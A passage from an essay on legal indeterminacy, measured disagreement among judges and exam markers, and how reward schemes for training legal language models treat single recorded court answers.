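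The pairs of opposing canons contradict each other less than they seem to. The canons on punctuation apply under different conditions, so they conflict only if lawyers disagree about whether the meaning is plain. Capps adds that people weigh opposing clues like these in every conversation. If a museum bans "cats, dogs and other animals", nobody concludes that it bans children, although humans are animals. He expects canons to be evenly balanced only rarely. But the judges in *Riggs* could not ask the legislature what it meant, as a visitor could ask the museum, and they still disagreed after hearing full argument.

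In the 1970s and 1980s, the American critical legal studies movement extended Llewellyn's criticism to legal rules in general. Its central claim, according to Yablon in *The Indeterminacy of the Law*, is that legal materials and judges' decisions are only loosely related. *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (Solum, 1987) collects the main arguments. One, from Duncan Kennedy, a leader of the movement, concerns a rule and a counter-rule that cover nearly the same facts. Suppose a builder demands more money halfway through a job and the owner agrees. Under the rule, the owner's promise isn't binding, because the builder gives nothing new in return. But under the counter-rule, it is binding if a judge finds that the two cancelled their old contract and made a new one at the higher price.

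Kennedy's conclusion in 1976 was cautious, but others went further. Clare Dalton wrote that lawyers can make opposing arguments with equal force, and David Kairys wrote that legal reasoning does not lead competent, fair-minded people to particular results. More recently, Pi's *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules* defends the strong view with two theorems meant to show that neither precedents nor statutes can limit the legally correct outcomes of any dispute.

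### Any result, several results or one

Solum's reply begins with definitions. Let I be the set of all the orders a judge could imaginably make in a case, and S the set of those she could reconcile with the law. The law is

- determinate if S contains exactly one result;
- indeterminate if S = I, so that she could justify anything;
- underdeterminate if S leaves out some of the results in I.

Strictly, the last definition also covers cases with a single permitted result, but Solum uses it for cases with several. The law is underdeterminate if, for example, the judge may fine the scooter rider or acquit him, but may not imprison him for life or confiscate his house. Solum calls a case hard if the permitted results include a win for each side, or if the choice among them matters substantially to the parties.

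Critical legal scholars often showed that a rule left courts some choice and concluded that it allowed any outcome. The US Constitution requires a president to be at least 35. Girardeau Spann argued that the underlying principle might be maturity, so a court could allow a precocious 34-year-old to qualify. Solum answers that even this reading would exclude an immature eleven-year-old.

A single easy case refutes the claim that law never determines a result. Solum observes that the first paragraph of his article does not slander the novelist Gore Vidal, and that someone who eats ice cream at home breaks no law. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy* (2004) gives a similar example, in which a man who spends a Sunday afternoon at a state beach does not violate a section of American antitrust law. Such examples are trivial, but there are countless others. Ken Kress argued in "Legal Indeterminacy"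 (1989) that easy cases are so common that the law is at most moderately indeterminate. He also criticised the inference that the law contradicts itself because the values behind it conflict. As Capps quotes him, this inference wrongly assumes that the forces that produce law "become law".

Defenders of the strong thesis can reply that no rule fixes its own application. For example, nothing in a traffic code rules out the reading that blue Mercedes cars are not "motor vehicles" on Tuesdays. Solum accepts that this is logically possible, but no court would take the argument seriously. Defenders can also say, as Joseph Singer did and Pi does, that judges' decisions are predictable for reasons outside the law, such as custom or ideology. Solum asks how these causes could produce decisions that match the rules if judges never follow them, and he found no adequate account of this in the critical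 literature.

Mark Tushnet limited the claim to interesting cases, including all those that the US Supreme Court decides. But the Court chooses many of its cases because the law is unsettled, so we would expect the law to leave those cases open. Tushnet also suggested that a case is interesting if a lawyer thinks it is worth pursuing. Solum replies that plaintiffs' lawyers often bring claims they are certain to win, and that defendants resist some of these claims only to gain time.

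Solum concedes that there may be a substantial set of indeterminate cases, and later writers mostly disagree about where those cases are found. Leiter (2024), in *How to Cabin the Realist Indeterminacy Thesis*, places them mainly in the appeal courts. He argues that indeterminacy arises when lawyers and judges in fact accept conflicting ways of interpreting the same sources. This is an empirical claim about the profession, so surveys and court records could support or undermine it.

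Solum's distinction between underdeterminate and indeterminate questions is important for scoring, but it helps little when a tester records only "liable" or "not liable". The law may exclude nearly every order a judge could imagine and still leave both of those answers open, so an underdeterminate question can look exactly like an indeterminate one in the tester's records.

### Matching an answer and checking it

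Capps argues that a question can have a right answer that people can't work out. If a machine has picked a number between one and twenty at random, there is a right answer about which number it picked, but a person can only guess it. In contrast, anyone can work out or look up that one side's pieces occupy sixteen squares at the start of a chess game. Capps thinks that hard cases lie between these two, because a competent judge can always make at least an educated guess. Etchemendy (2021), in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality*, likewise separates the claim that the law is complete from the claim that lawyers can determine its answers.

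If Dworkin is right, nearly every legal question has a right answer for a model to match. A ruling in Tom's favour is evidence of that answer, but the judge may have been wrong. To check, a grader would have to work out the best justification of the settled law, using her own view of political morality. Another careful grader with different convictions might mark the same answer wrong. They would have no neutral way to settle who was right, so the score would measure agreement with one fallible judge.

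If Hart is right and Tom's case falls in a gap in the law, the question had no correct answer until the court decided it. A model that answered "invalid" the day before made no mistake about the law, even if the court then ruled for Tom. After the ruling, "valid" is the correct answer for courts bound by it. Hart remarked in his postscript that it makes no practical difference to a judge whether her moral judgement reveals existing law or makes new law, because she must make the best judgement she can in either case. It does matter for grading, because the ruling can show that the earlier answer was wrong only if the law had already settled the case.

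The theories also differ on whether a model can be right to answer "the law does not settle this". Hart and Raz hold that this answer is correct when the law has a gap, whereas Dworkin holds that it is almost always false. A tester who gives the answer no marks therefore sides with Dworkin, perhaps unintentionally. She can avoid the dispute by asking how the court ruled or will rule, which has a factual answer under every theory, but the score then measures how well the model predicts rulings.

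A tester can score easy cases under any of these theories. Dworkin, Hart and Raz would all agree that a pilot who lands for fun in one of Rother's parks without consent has broken the by-law. They could also agree that some answers to a hard case are wrong, such as life imprisonment for riding a scooter. But even defenders of right answers make an exception for remedies. Dworkin left them out of his thesis, and Capps does so too because several combinations of prison, fines, probation and community service might be equally good. Someone who accepts their views on liability could therefore still doubt that each case has one correct sentence.

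## How often do judges and examiners disagree?

Even people who think legal questions have a single right answer accept that there may be several right sentences for the same offender. Sentencing is also where researchers have measured disagreement between judges most directly. In the spring of 1974, the federal trial judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed to sentence the same offenders on paper.

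### Fifty judges and the same files

*The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes the experiment, in which fifty judges received up to 30 presentence reports, which probation officers write about an offender before sentencing. The first 20 were real reports with the names and places changed, chosen to reflect the circuit's ordinary cases.

In an extortion case, sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In a bank robbery case, they ranged from five to 18 years. In both cases, at least six judges chose 15 years or more and at least six others chose five years or less, so a few eccentric judges can't account for the spread. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to send the offender to prison at all. They still disagreed in 12 cases after Partridge and Eldridge excluded the five harshest and five mildest sentences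 in each.

The judges knew that nobody would serve these sentences, which may have made them less careful. To check this, Partridge and Eldridge compared only the sentences that judges with more than about five years on the bench gave in eight cases of familiar kinds. The spread of sentences was much the same. The experiment also removed an ordinary source of disagreement by giving every judge an identical report, while real probation officers describe similar offenders differently. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that the results reasonably approximated what happened in court.

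But federal statutes at the time let these judges choose from a wide range of sentences, and nearly all their choices were lawful. They mostly weren't disagreeing about the law. The study therefore measures how differently judges use their discretion, not how often they would disagree about whether a contract is valid. Congress later narrowed that discretion with sentencing guidelines that took effect in 1987.

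*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, 2016) reports a more recent experiment, on a question of law. US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn varied a precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect on the decisions, but the defendant's characteristics did. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned those characteristics. The result shows that written reasons can be a poor guide to why judges disagree, but not that judges ignore strong precedents, because Spamann and Klöhn deliberately used a weak one.

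### Cases assigned at random

Courts that assign cases at random provide a natural experiment on how much judges disagree. American immigration judges, for example, decide whether asylum applicants would face persecution for reasons such as race, religion or political opinion, and in many courts a clerk assigns these cases at random. Each judge therefore receives equally strong cases on average, so if one judge grants asylum far more often than a colleague over hundreds of cases, the difference must come from the judges.

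*Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombian asylum applicants in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another in the same building. The chance of winning also varied strongly with the judge's gender and previous career, neither of which is a legal reason to grant asylum.

Comparisons between cities are weaker evidence. According to Reason's *Oh, to Be Chinese in Orlando*, 54 per cent of applicants won in San Francisco between January 2000 and August 2004, compared with 12 per cent in Atlanta and 40 per cent nationally. Some of that gap may arise because applicants in different cities come from different countries.

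The differences between judges have lasted. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, examined court records from 1994 to early 2005 and found wide gaps throughout. The US attorney general ordered a review in 2006, but TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* reported the same problem eleven years later. The differences are also regular enough to help predict decisions. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, a machine-learning model predicted final outcomes with about 80 per cent accuracy when a case opened, using little more than the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality.

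Grant rates are only an indirect measure of disagreement, because no two judges decide the same case. Suppose that one judge grants a share a of her cases and another a share b, and let D be the share of cases that they would decide differently. Then

$$|a-b| \le D \le \min(a+b,\ 2-a-b)$$

If one judge would grant 30 per cent of a set of cases and another would grant 60 per cent, they would disagree in at least 30 per cent of the cases and possibly in 90 per cent. Equal rates don't show that judges agree, because two judges who would each grant 40 per cent might agree in every case or disagree in 80 per cent.

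### Dissents, reversals and the disputes that settle

US federal appeal courts usually hear cases in panels of three judges. A judge dissents in only a few per cent of cases, and the courts reverse fewer than one in ten of the decisions they review. The Supreme Court reverses roughly two-thirds of the decisions it reviews, and its justices have been unanimous in somewhat under half of their cases in recent terms.

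None of these figures measures how often the law is uncertain. Appeal judges may keep quiet about a disagreement because a dissent takes time and can annoy colleagues. They also defer to trial judges on many points, so they may uphold a decision they would not have made themselves. The Supreme Court's figures are high partly because it often picks questions that have divided the lower courts. A reversal also need not mean that the lower court made a mistake. The First Circuit, for example, was following precedent when it ruled on the *Super Scoop*.

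George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained a more general bias in "The Selection of Disputes for Litigation" (1984). Suppose a builder sues for an amount J. The builder thinks he will win with probability p, and the owner puts the builder's chance at q. Going to trial costs the two sides C in total. In a simplified version of the model, the builder will accept any settlement above pJ less his own costs, and the owner will pay anything up to qJ plus hers. They go to trial only if no sum satisfies both, which means that

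$$(p-q)J > C$$

Suppose J is $100,000 and C is $30,000. If the law and facts clearly favour the builder, he might put his chances of winning at 95 per cent and the owner might put them at 90. That difference of 5 percentage points is worth $5,000, which is less than the cost of a trial, so they settle. If the law and facts favour neither side clearly, he might estimate his chances at 70 per cent and she might estimate them at 30. That difference is worth $40,000, which is more than the cost of a trial, so they go to court.

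Trials come disproportionately from doubtful cases, because both sides can usually predict the outcome of a clear case and have less reason to take it to trial. Priest and Klein predicted that if the parties have equal stakes, the share of trials won by plaintiffs will approach half as the parties' estimates become very accurate, whatever the legal rule. A 50 per cent win rate therefore does not show that judges decide at random. Appeals are selected in a similar way, because losers who expect to lose again often give up. Most legal questions never become disputes. Even among the cases that judges do decide, Cox (2023) describes widespread agreement about the outcomes of ordinary ones.

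The selection is imperfect. An insurer may fight a hopeless case to discourage other claims, and, as Solum noted, some defendants resist only to gain time. An asylum applicant can't negotiate a compromise with the government, so the model explains little about the cases in *Refugee Roulette*. But in civil litigation it is fairly clear that test questions collected from reported judgments will be harder and more contested than the legal questions a solicitor meets in a normal week.

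### Examiners marking the same script

Exams avoid this problem to some extent, because they have no equivalent of settlement. Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, put the same one-hour contracts question into final exams at 16 American law schools. They collected five answers from each school and sent copies of all 80 to the professors, who graded them on a five-point scale. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, counts 17 professors.

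The intraclass correlation was .58. Roughly, this means that 58 per cent of the variation in individual grades came from differences between the answers, and the rest from differences between graders and from chance. The average of all the professors' grades had a reliability of .96. A standard formula connects the two figures. If one grader has reliability ρ, the average of k graders has reliability

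$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = .58 and k = 17, this gives .96. Another panel of 17 similar professors would rank the answers in almost the same order, but any one professor's ranking could differ considerably. A panel of two would reach only .73. Klein and Hart read their result as high agreement, while Nagl cites it as evidence of wide disagreement. Both descriptions are fair, since the first applies to a panel and the second to a professor grading alone, which is how most real exams are graded.

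Even a reliable average grade may not be a good measure of legal skill. The professors' average grades correlated .56 with answer length, .25 with handwriting quality, and .63 with the average grades that two laymen gave. Some of what the professors agreed about was therefore visible to people who did not know contract law. It may still have been relevant to legal skill, since long answers may contain more law and an untrained reader can recognise a clear argument.

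German examiners use a scale from 0 to 18, with 4 as the pass mark. For *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("Every Marking a Different Grade"), Hufeld took 15 students' answers to a University of Munich mock exam about the withdrawal of a pub licence. He gave 23 markers ten answers each and a model solution, so each answer received 15 or 16 grades. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average. One answer's grades ranged from 2, a clear fail, to 11. Four answers had a failing average, but 27 of their 61 grades were passes.

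The figure of 6.47 overstates how much a student's grade would typically change with a different marker, because the gap between the highest and lowest grades grows as more people mark. The average standard deviation was 1.85 points. If grades follow a normal distribution, as Hufeld assumes, two randomly chosen markers will differ on average by 2/√π times that amount, or about 2.1 points. Bavaria's state exam uses a third marker only when the first two differ by at least three points, so a typical gap would not lead to a third marking, even though two points can decide whether a student near the pass mark fails.

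Markers agree more closely when they are told how many points each part of an answer is worth. In *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 answers from a public-law mock exam to 14 paid markers. Six markers had only a model solution, while the other eight also had a scheme that allotted points to each section and converted the total into a grade.

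| | Model solution only | With point scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Markers | 6 | 8 |
| Average grade | 6.07 | 5.89 |
| Average gap between highest and lowest grade | 5.25 | 2.94 |
| Average standard deviation | 2.01 | 1.08 |

The gap fell by 44 per cent, even though the group with the scheme was larger and so had more chances to produce an extreme grade. For one weak answer, the markers without the scheme gave grades from 0 to 6, while those with it all gave 2 or 3. The average grade hardly changed, so the scheme didn't make markers harsher or more lenient overall. This was a single exam with few markers, but the effect is large.

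If a marking scheme rewards only its author's solution, examiners may agree more closely but undervalue other good answers. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Korrekturleitfaden*, a guide for markers, warns that model solutions often show just one possible route and that any well-reasoned answer can in principle earn a good grade. A marker who follows this advice will disagree about an unusual answer with one who follows the model solution strictly, but they will agree if both follow it strictly.

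### Error, severity and defensible readings

Different causes can produce identical figures for disagreement. One judge may have missed a document or misunderstood a statute, and would probably change her mind if someone pointed out the error. Two judges may assess a case the same way but differ in severity or ideology, because they demand different amounts of proof or give different weight to liberty and public safety. Or they may read the same sources differently, each with a sound argument.

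Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, separates inconsistency between judges from legal indeterminacy and from judicial error, and asks what court records can show about each. The economist Norris offers a model that helps with part of the problem. A judge allows a claim if

$$s + e > t$$

where s is the claim's true strength, e is the judge's mistake in assessing it and t is the threshold she applies. A severe judge has a high threshold, while an inconsistent one makes mistakes that vary widely from case to case. Suppose two judges both correctly rate a claim at 60, but one requires 50 and the other 70. They will disagree about this claim in a predictable direction, and the judge with the higher threshold will never allow a claim that the other rejects.

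Almost all of the Second Circuit's judges were harsher than their colleagues in some cases and more lenient in others, and Partridge and Eldridge concluded that the few consistently severe or lenient judges contributed little to the disparity. Partridge and Eldridge also used ten further cases to test whether features such as heroin addiction and a guilty plea explained the disparity. The judges disagreed about how to treat some of these features, but this had no noticeable effect overall. Hufeld's markers were similarly mixed. Two of them gave average grades almost four points apart, but another gave two answers the lowest grade they received from any marker and a third answer the highest it received.

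Researchers who use ideology to explain judges' decisions need to measure it independently of those decisions. If a researcher calls a judge conservative because of her asylum decisions, he can't then use her conservatism to explain them without circular reasoning. *What Is Judicial Ideology, and How Should We Measure It?* (Fischman and Law, 2009) compares proxies for ideology with scores based on a judge's own decisions and scores borrowed from another setting. A proxy such as the party of the president who appointed the judge avoids this problem, but it is crude.

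Separating errors from defensible readings is harder. If two judges disagree about what counts as persecution, they will assign different strengths to the same claim, and Norris's model will treat the difference as inconsistency even if both readings are sound. Researchers could learn more by giving a judge the same file again after several months. If she contradicts her earlier decision without a new argument, carelessness or chance is a likely explanation. Researchers could also show each judge the other's reasons. A judge who discovers that she overlooked a deadline will probably change her decision. If both judges keep their decisions, and other lawyers who don't know the outcome find both arguments sound, there is much stronger evidence that both answers are defensible.

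Another way to test why people disagree is to clarify the rule's wording. If they then agree more, unclear wording was probably part of the cause. Nagl reports that three Thai bar examiners agreed much more where their grading regulation was explicit. But clearer wording also prevents mistakes, so this test works best alongside the judges' reasons and their reactions to each other's arguments.

Without evidence of this kind, disagreement can't refute Dworkin's claim that nearly every legal question has a right answer, because judges could disagree equally often whether or not the claim is true. If two judges would decide 30 per cent of their cases differently and every case has one right answer, at least one judge is wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 15 per cent. But they may have made no mistakes if both answers are defensible whenever they disagree.

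Agreement doesn't show that an answer is correct either. Most earlier courts rejected *Riggs*, but most lawyers now accept it. Either the earlier courts were wrong or the law has since changed, and we can't determine which by counting the judges on each side.

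## What does scoring against one recorded answer reward?

Developers who train legal models usually have one answer to each question, from one court or exam board, and they reward the model for matching it. They rarely know how a hundred judges would decide the same question. The effect of rewarding a match depends on how reliable the answer is and on whether the reward includes anything else.

### Where recorded answers come from

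Some recorded answers come from exam keys. JEC-QA contains 26,365 multiple-choice questions about Chinese law, each with four options. Examiners can invent facts that leave no doubt about the answer, so a key can be more dependable than a ruling. But such questions leave out much of the uncertainty that brings people to court.

Other recorded answers are rulings. CAIL2018, a widely used collection of Chinese criminal judgments, records the statutory article the court applied, the charge and the prison term for each case. Articles and charges come from the criminal code, so a program can compare them as easily as it compares numbers. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, built a newer collection from 2024–2026 judgments, with 192 charges and 176 articles. They kept only cases with one defendant, and most of these involve a single charge.

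The facts given to the model usually come from the same judgment as the answer. Judges write those facts after hearing both sides and deciding which evidence to believe. A lawyer giving advice before a trial has no such summary, so a model may match rulings more often in a test than in practice.

### How developers reward a match

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, trained a small model on exam questions. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer the questions and kept its reasoning where the answer exactly matched the key. For a tenth of the questions it got wrong, they gave another model the question and the key and asked it for an explanation. After further filtering, they trained their own model to imitate about 17,000 of these worked answers, and then used GRPO on 8,000 questions with the reward

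$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{acc}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{legal}}$$

Here R_acc is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise, and R_format is 1 if the layout is right. R_legal is a grade of 0, 1 or 2 that another model gives the reasoning, partly for agreeing with the standard answer. Cai and colleagues added this grade because they thought matching rules were too crude for complex legal questions, and wanted the reasoning to apply a rule to the facts and cite the law properly. But its weight is small. A response with the right option, the right layout and reasoning graded 0 scores 1.0, while one with the wrong option, the right layout and reasoning graded 2 scores 0.3.

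The model's average score on three Chinese legal benchmarks rose from 46.6 to 48.0 per cent after imitation and to 50.4 after reinforcement learning. It reached 53.2 when the model also drafted several answers and revised the weak ones. The model improved faster and ended with higher accuracy when its training included the legal grade. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they compared final answers and did not evaluate the reasoning step by step, so their results show that the model matched the recorded answers more often, but not whether it argued better.

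In *LEGAL∆* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the extra term measures how much the reasoning contributes to the answer. Dai and colleagues observed that legal models often answer at once, and that rewards for correctness overlook the quality and depth of the reasoning. They therefore multiplied the correctness score by a second factor:

$$R_{\text{info}} = R_{\text{correct}} \times \sigma\big(T\,[\ell(a \mid q, r) - \ell(a \mid q)]\big)$$

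The symbol ℓ is the model's average raw score for the words of answer a, calculated once given the question q and the model's own reasoning r, and once given only the question. T is a constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the reasoning doesn't change the model's confidence, the factor is 0.5. Because this factor multiplies the correctness score, a response that scores zero for correctness gets no credit for its reasoning.

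On tasks like those they had trained on, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 61.4 to 71.4, and a 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 64.2 to 72.2. When Dai and colleagues removed the confidence factor from the larger model's training, its average on a slightly different set of measures fell from 73.5 to 70.5, mostly because its sentencing predictions got worse. The confidence factor therefore seems to help models match recorded answers, but a misleading argument can raise a model's confidence, just as a sound one can.

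Kang and colleagues worried that a model might name the right charge while relying on a statute that does not support it. Their reward weights the legal result at 0.75, structure at 0.0625 and consistency at 0.1875. The structure term checks that the response extracts the facts, analyses the statutes, determines the charge and predicts the sentence, and that each part is long enough. The consistency term uses statistics from past cases to check whether the facts make the cited article likely, whether the article goes with the charge, and whether the sentence is typical for that charge.

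They measured the effect by adding components one at a time to a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Training | Articles | Charges | Sentence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked answers | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.391 | 0.622 |
| Adding a reward for outcomes only | 0.896 | 0.869 | 0.454 | 0.678 |
| Adding structure and consistency terms | 0.919 | 0.908 | 0.501 | 0.747 |
| Adding extra weight for legally important passages | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.536 | 0.791 |

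The third row also includes a change in how training weights uncertain words, which had little effect by itself. The consistency column is weak evidence, because the reward uses the same statistics. But the other columns show that rewards for something besides the outcome helped the model match more outcomes. Three legal experts also compared a larger model's reasoning before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. They approved 77 per cent of its charge steps after training, up from 59 per cent. They didn't rate a model trained on outcomes alone, so their ratings can't show how much of the improvement came from the added reward terms.

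Sentences need a different kind of comparison, because two prison terms can be close without being equal. If the court imposed s months and the model predicts ŝ, the sentence mark is

$$e^{-3\,|\hat{s}-s|/s}$$

In one case, a man pushed his neighbour during an argument and the neighbour's leg broke. The court sentenced him to 12 months. The model predicted 10 months and scored 0.61. A prediction of 18 months would have scored 0.22, although the statute allows up to three years. The formula counts any difference from the court's sentence as an error, even when the predicted sentence is lawful.

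A more recent system gives outcomes even higher priority. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) criticise outcome rewards for ignoring whether the intermediate reasoning is legally sound. They keep the outcome score as a permanent reward and add six auxiliary rewards one at a time, including checks that the cited statutes exist and that they fit the conclusion. Training drops each auxiliary reward when the model's overall score on a separate set of cases stops improving, so it could drop the check for invented statutes while the model is still inventing some. The method raised a model's average score on a benchmark of 3,462 Chinese cases from 0.641 to 0.779, but the imitation stage alone had already raised it to 0.767.

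### Eight answers and one ruling

The effect on arguments is easiest to see in a single group of answers. Suppose a developer trains a model on the scooter case with an outcome reward and nothing else. The court fined the rider, so the recorded answer is "liable". The model writes eight answers, of which five conclude "liable" and three "not liable". The share of matches is s = 5/8, and the GRPO formula gives

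$$A_{\text{match}} = \sqrt{\frac{3/8}{5/8}} \approx +0.77, \qquad A_{\text{other}} = -\sqrt{\frac{5/8}{3/8}} \approx -1.29$$

If one of the five matching answers cites a by-law that doesn't exist, it still has an advantage of +0.77, so training also makes the invented by-law more probable. One of the three other answers might explain, with good authority, why the ban covers only vehicles that endanger passers-by, but its advantage is −1.29, the same as that of an answer that says scooters are animals.

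If the same rider had come before a judge who read the rule narrowly, the recorded answer would be "not liable". The three answers that reach this conclusion would get +1.29 each and the other five −0.77. Training would push the model in the opposite direction, even though its eight answers and the by-law would be the same.

The penalty for disagreeing with the recorded answer also grows as the model learns. If seven of eight answers say "liable", each of them gets +0.38 and the one that disagrees gets −2.65. This is useful in arithmetic, where the last wrong answers should be corrected strongly, but in the scooter case the dissenting answer may be the only one that presents the rider's side.

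### Confidence when judges disagree

A developer might hope that a model trained on many such cases would learn how divided judges are. Suppose that 60 of 100 judges would find for party A on a certain kind of question and 40 for party B. A case goes to one of these judges at random, and the developer records the ruling. If the model answers A with probability x, its expected reward is

$$0.6x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.4 + 0.2x$$

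Always answering A earns an average reward of 0.60. Answering A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, in proportion to the judges' views, earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Answering B any of the time lowers the average, so the best policy is to answer A every time, just as it would be if all 100 judges agreed. A model that replied "probably A, but a substantial minority of judges would disagree" would give better advice, but a program that looks only for "A" or "B" would give it no credit for the second half of the sentence.

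These are averages over many similar questions. On any one question, training uses only the recorded ruling, so if the judge found for B, the model becomes less likely to answer A.

Asking for probabilities solves part of the problem. The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, penalises a forecast by the square of its error. If the model reports probability p that A will win, the penalty is (1 − p)² when A wins and p² when B wins. In the example, the expected penalty is

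$$0.6(1-p)^2 + 0.4p^2 = (p-0.6)^2 + 0.24$$

The expected penalty is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.24. It is 0.40 if the model reports certainty that A will win and 0.25 if it reports even odds. The model now does best by reporting how divided the judges are. But a forecast of 55 per cent has an expected penalty only 0.0025 higher than the best one, so it takes many cases to tell the two apart.

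The Brier score still does not measure the quality of the argument. Two models that both reported 60 per cent would get the same score, even if one explained exactly what divides the judges and the other recited irrelevant statutes.

Sometimes a developer can use the votes of several judges instead of a single result. At the European Court of Human Rights, seven judges usually decide a contested case, and a recorded answer of "violation" looks the same whether they voted seven to nil or four to three. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, collected the votes in about 11,000 of the court's cases and compared them with the confidence of models trained to predict the results. The models' confidence was a poor match for how divided the judges were. Votes can also hide judges' doubts, but they include information about disagreement that a single label leaves out.

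### Right answers with poor reasoning

In mathematics, developers have some reason to hope that a model which often reaches the right answer is reasoning well. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested whether this holds in law, using recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court asks whether a state interfered with expression, and whether the interference had a basis in law, served a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts and asked it to assess the complaint and predict the ruling.

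The study used three prompts. One gave no guidance on how to reason, one gave a legal expert's detailed version of the court's four questions, and one had the model work out a method from the court's official guide. Three senior law students then compared the model's assessments with the court's and rated how comprehensive each step was on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Prompt | Rated comprehensiveness | Accuracy |
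|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 3.95 | 0.82 |
| Expert's method | 4.45 | 0.77 |
| Method inferred from the guide | 4.22 | 0.77 |
| Always answering "violation" | not rated | 0.77 |

The expert's prompt produced the most comprehensive reasoning but no gain in accuracy. Always answering "violation" would have been just as accurate, because the court found a violation in 77 per cent of the cases. The reasoning was rated almost equally good for correct and incorrect predictions, at 4.27 and 4.20 on average, and the correlation between rating and correctness was 0.08.

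The study had only 22 cases, so the difference between 0.82 and 0.77 is one case, which is too little to conclude that better reasoning lowers accuracy. With 60 rated answers, the result is also compatible with a true correlation of about 0.3. The raters were students, and although they usually came within a point of each other, so many of their ratings were high that they agreed little more than chance would predict. The study does show that accuracy can be a very poor measure of reasoning when one outcome is much more common than the other.

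A label of "violation" or "no violation" does not record the reasoning of the court or the model. One case concerned printouts sent to a Turkish prisoner. With the expert's prompt, the model suggested that withholding them was probably unlawful, relying partly on a Turkish court's decision that a higher court had overturned. It then moved on to the remaining questions without reaching a firm conclusion. The European court accepted that the interference was lawful, partly because the parties did not dispute it, which was information the model did not have. The model's answer also left out the practical reason for the ruling: prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages.

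Kang and colleagues saw a model learn to justify answers it already had. The larger model that wrote their worked examples could see each court's judgment, and in early experiments it argued backwards from the result. They changed its instructions so that it had to argue from the facts to the sentence, and compared models trained on the two sets of examples. Legal collaborators then altered one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the seriousness of an injury. The model trained on backward explanations changed its answer in the legally expected direction in 60 per cent of the cases, and the other model did so in 83 per cent.

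On ordinary cases, the two models' sentence scores were much closer, at 0.522 and 0.551, so a developer who looked only at those scores could easily have missed how differently the models responded to the facts. The altered cases reveal more because each new fact works like a defeater, so it should change the conclusion if the model's answer depends on the argument. Developers can use this test without grading any reasoning, because it compares only answers, as long as a lawyer can say what the altered fact should change.

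### Marks for the issues as well as the order

Another approach is to take more than one answer from each judgment. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) does this with LEGIT, a collection of 24,406 Korean district court judgments, split into 24,106 for training and 300 for testing.

Lee and colleagues tried to keep only cases in which the law determines the court's final order. They excluded criminal cases, because judges can choose a sentence within a range. They also removed civil and administrative judgments containing any of four phrases, including "compensation for damages" and "negligence rate", which suggest that the judge had discretion over an amount. This filter deals sensibly with remedies, but it does not remove disputes about what a word means or whether an exception applies, so some remaining questions could still have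 several defensible answers.

A language model then turned each judgment into a tree of issues. In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy claimed 54 million won after the insured person was found dead with a rice cake in the mouth. The claim for payment is at the top of the tree. The next level is whether the insurer had to pay, which divides into whether the death was sudden and fortuitous and whether it had an external cause. The beneficiaries said the person had choked, while the insurer pointed to earlier fainting after heavy drinking. The court accepted that the death was sudden and fortuitous but dismissed the claim because there was insufficient proof of choking.

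A response gets 5 points if its final order matches the court's, up to 2 for raising the issues in the tree, and up to 3 for reaching the court's conclusions on them, for a maximum of 10. With N issues below the top of the tree, each is worth 2/N points for coverage and 3/N for correctness. The insurance case has three such issues, so a response that gets the order right, covers two issues and resolves both as the court did earns 5 + 1.33 + 2 = 8.33.

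The final order still has the most influence on the score. In the insurance case, a response consisting only of the word "dismissed" would earn 5 points. In a case where the court awards money, a response that resolves every issue as the court did but gives the wrong starting date for interest could also earn 5.

To test the scheme, two groups of Korean lawyers marked the same responses to 44 problems. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was .87, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is much higher than the agreement among the law professors who graded contracts essays, but the lawyers had a narrower task. They had to say whether a response raised an issue and whether its conclusion matched the court's. Their agreement shows that people can check such a match reliably, but it doesn't show whether another conclusion would have been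 defensible.

Lee and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model using the LEGIT score as the reward, and its average score rose from 4.02 to 4.77. When they rewarded only the final order, the average score rose to 4.31, and the model got fewer final orders right than the one trained on the full score. They trained each version once, so chance may explain some of the difference, but the result agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that rewarding intermediate steps can improve outcomes more than rewarding outcomes alone.

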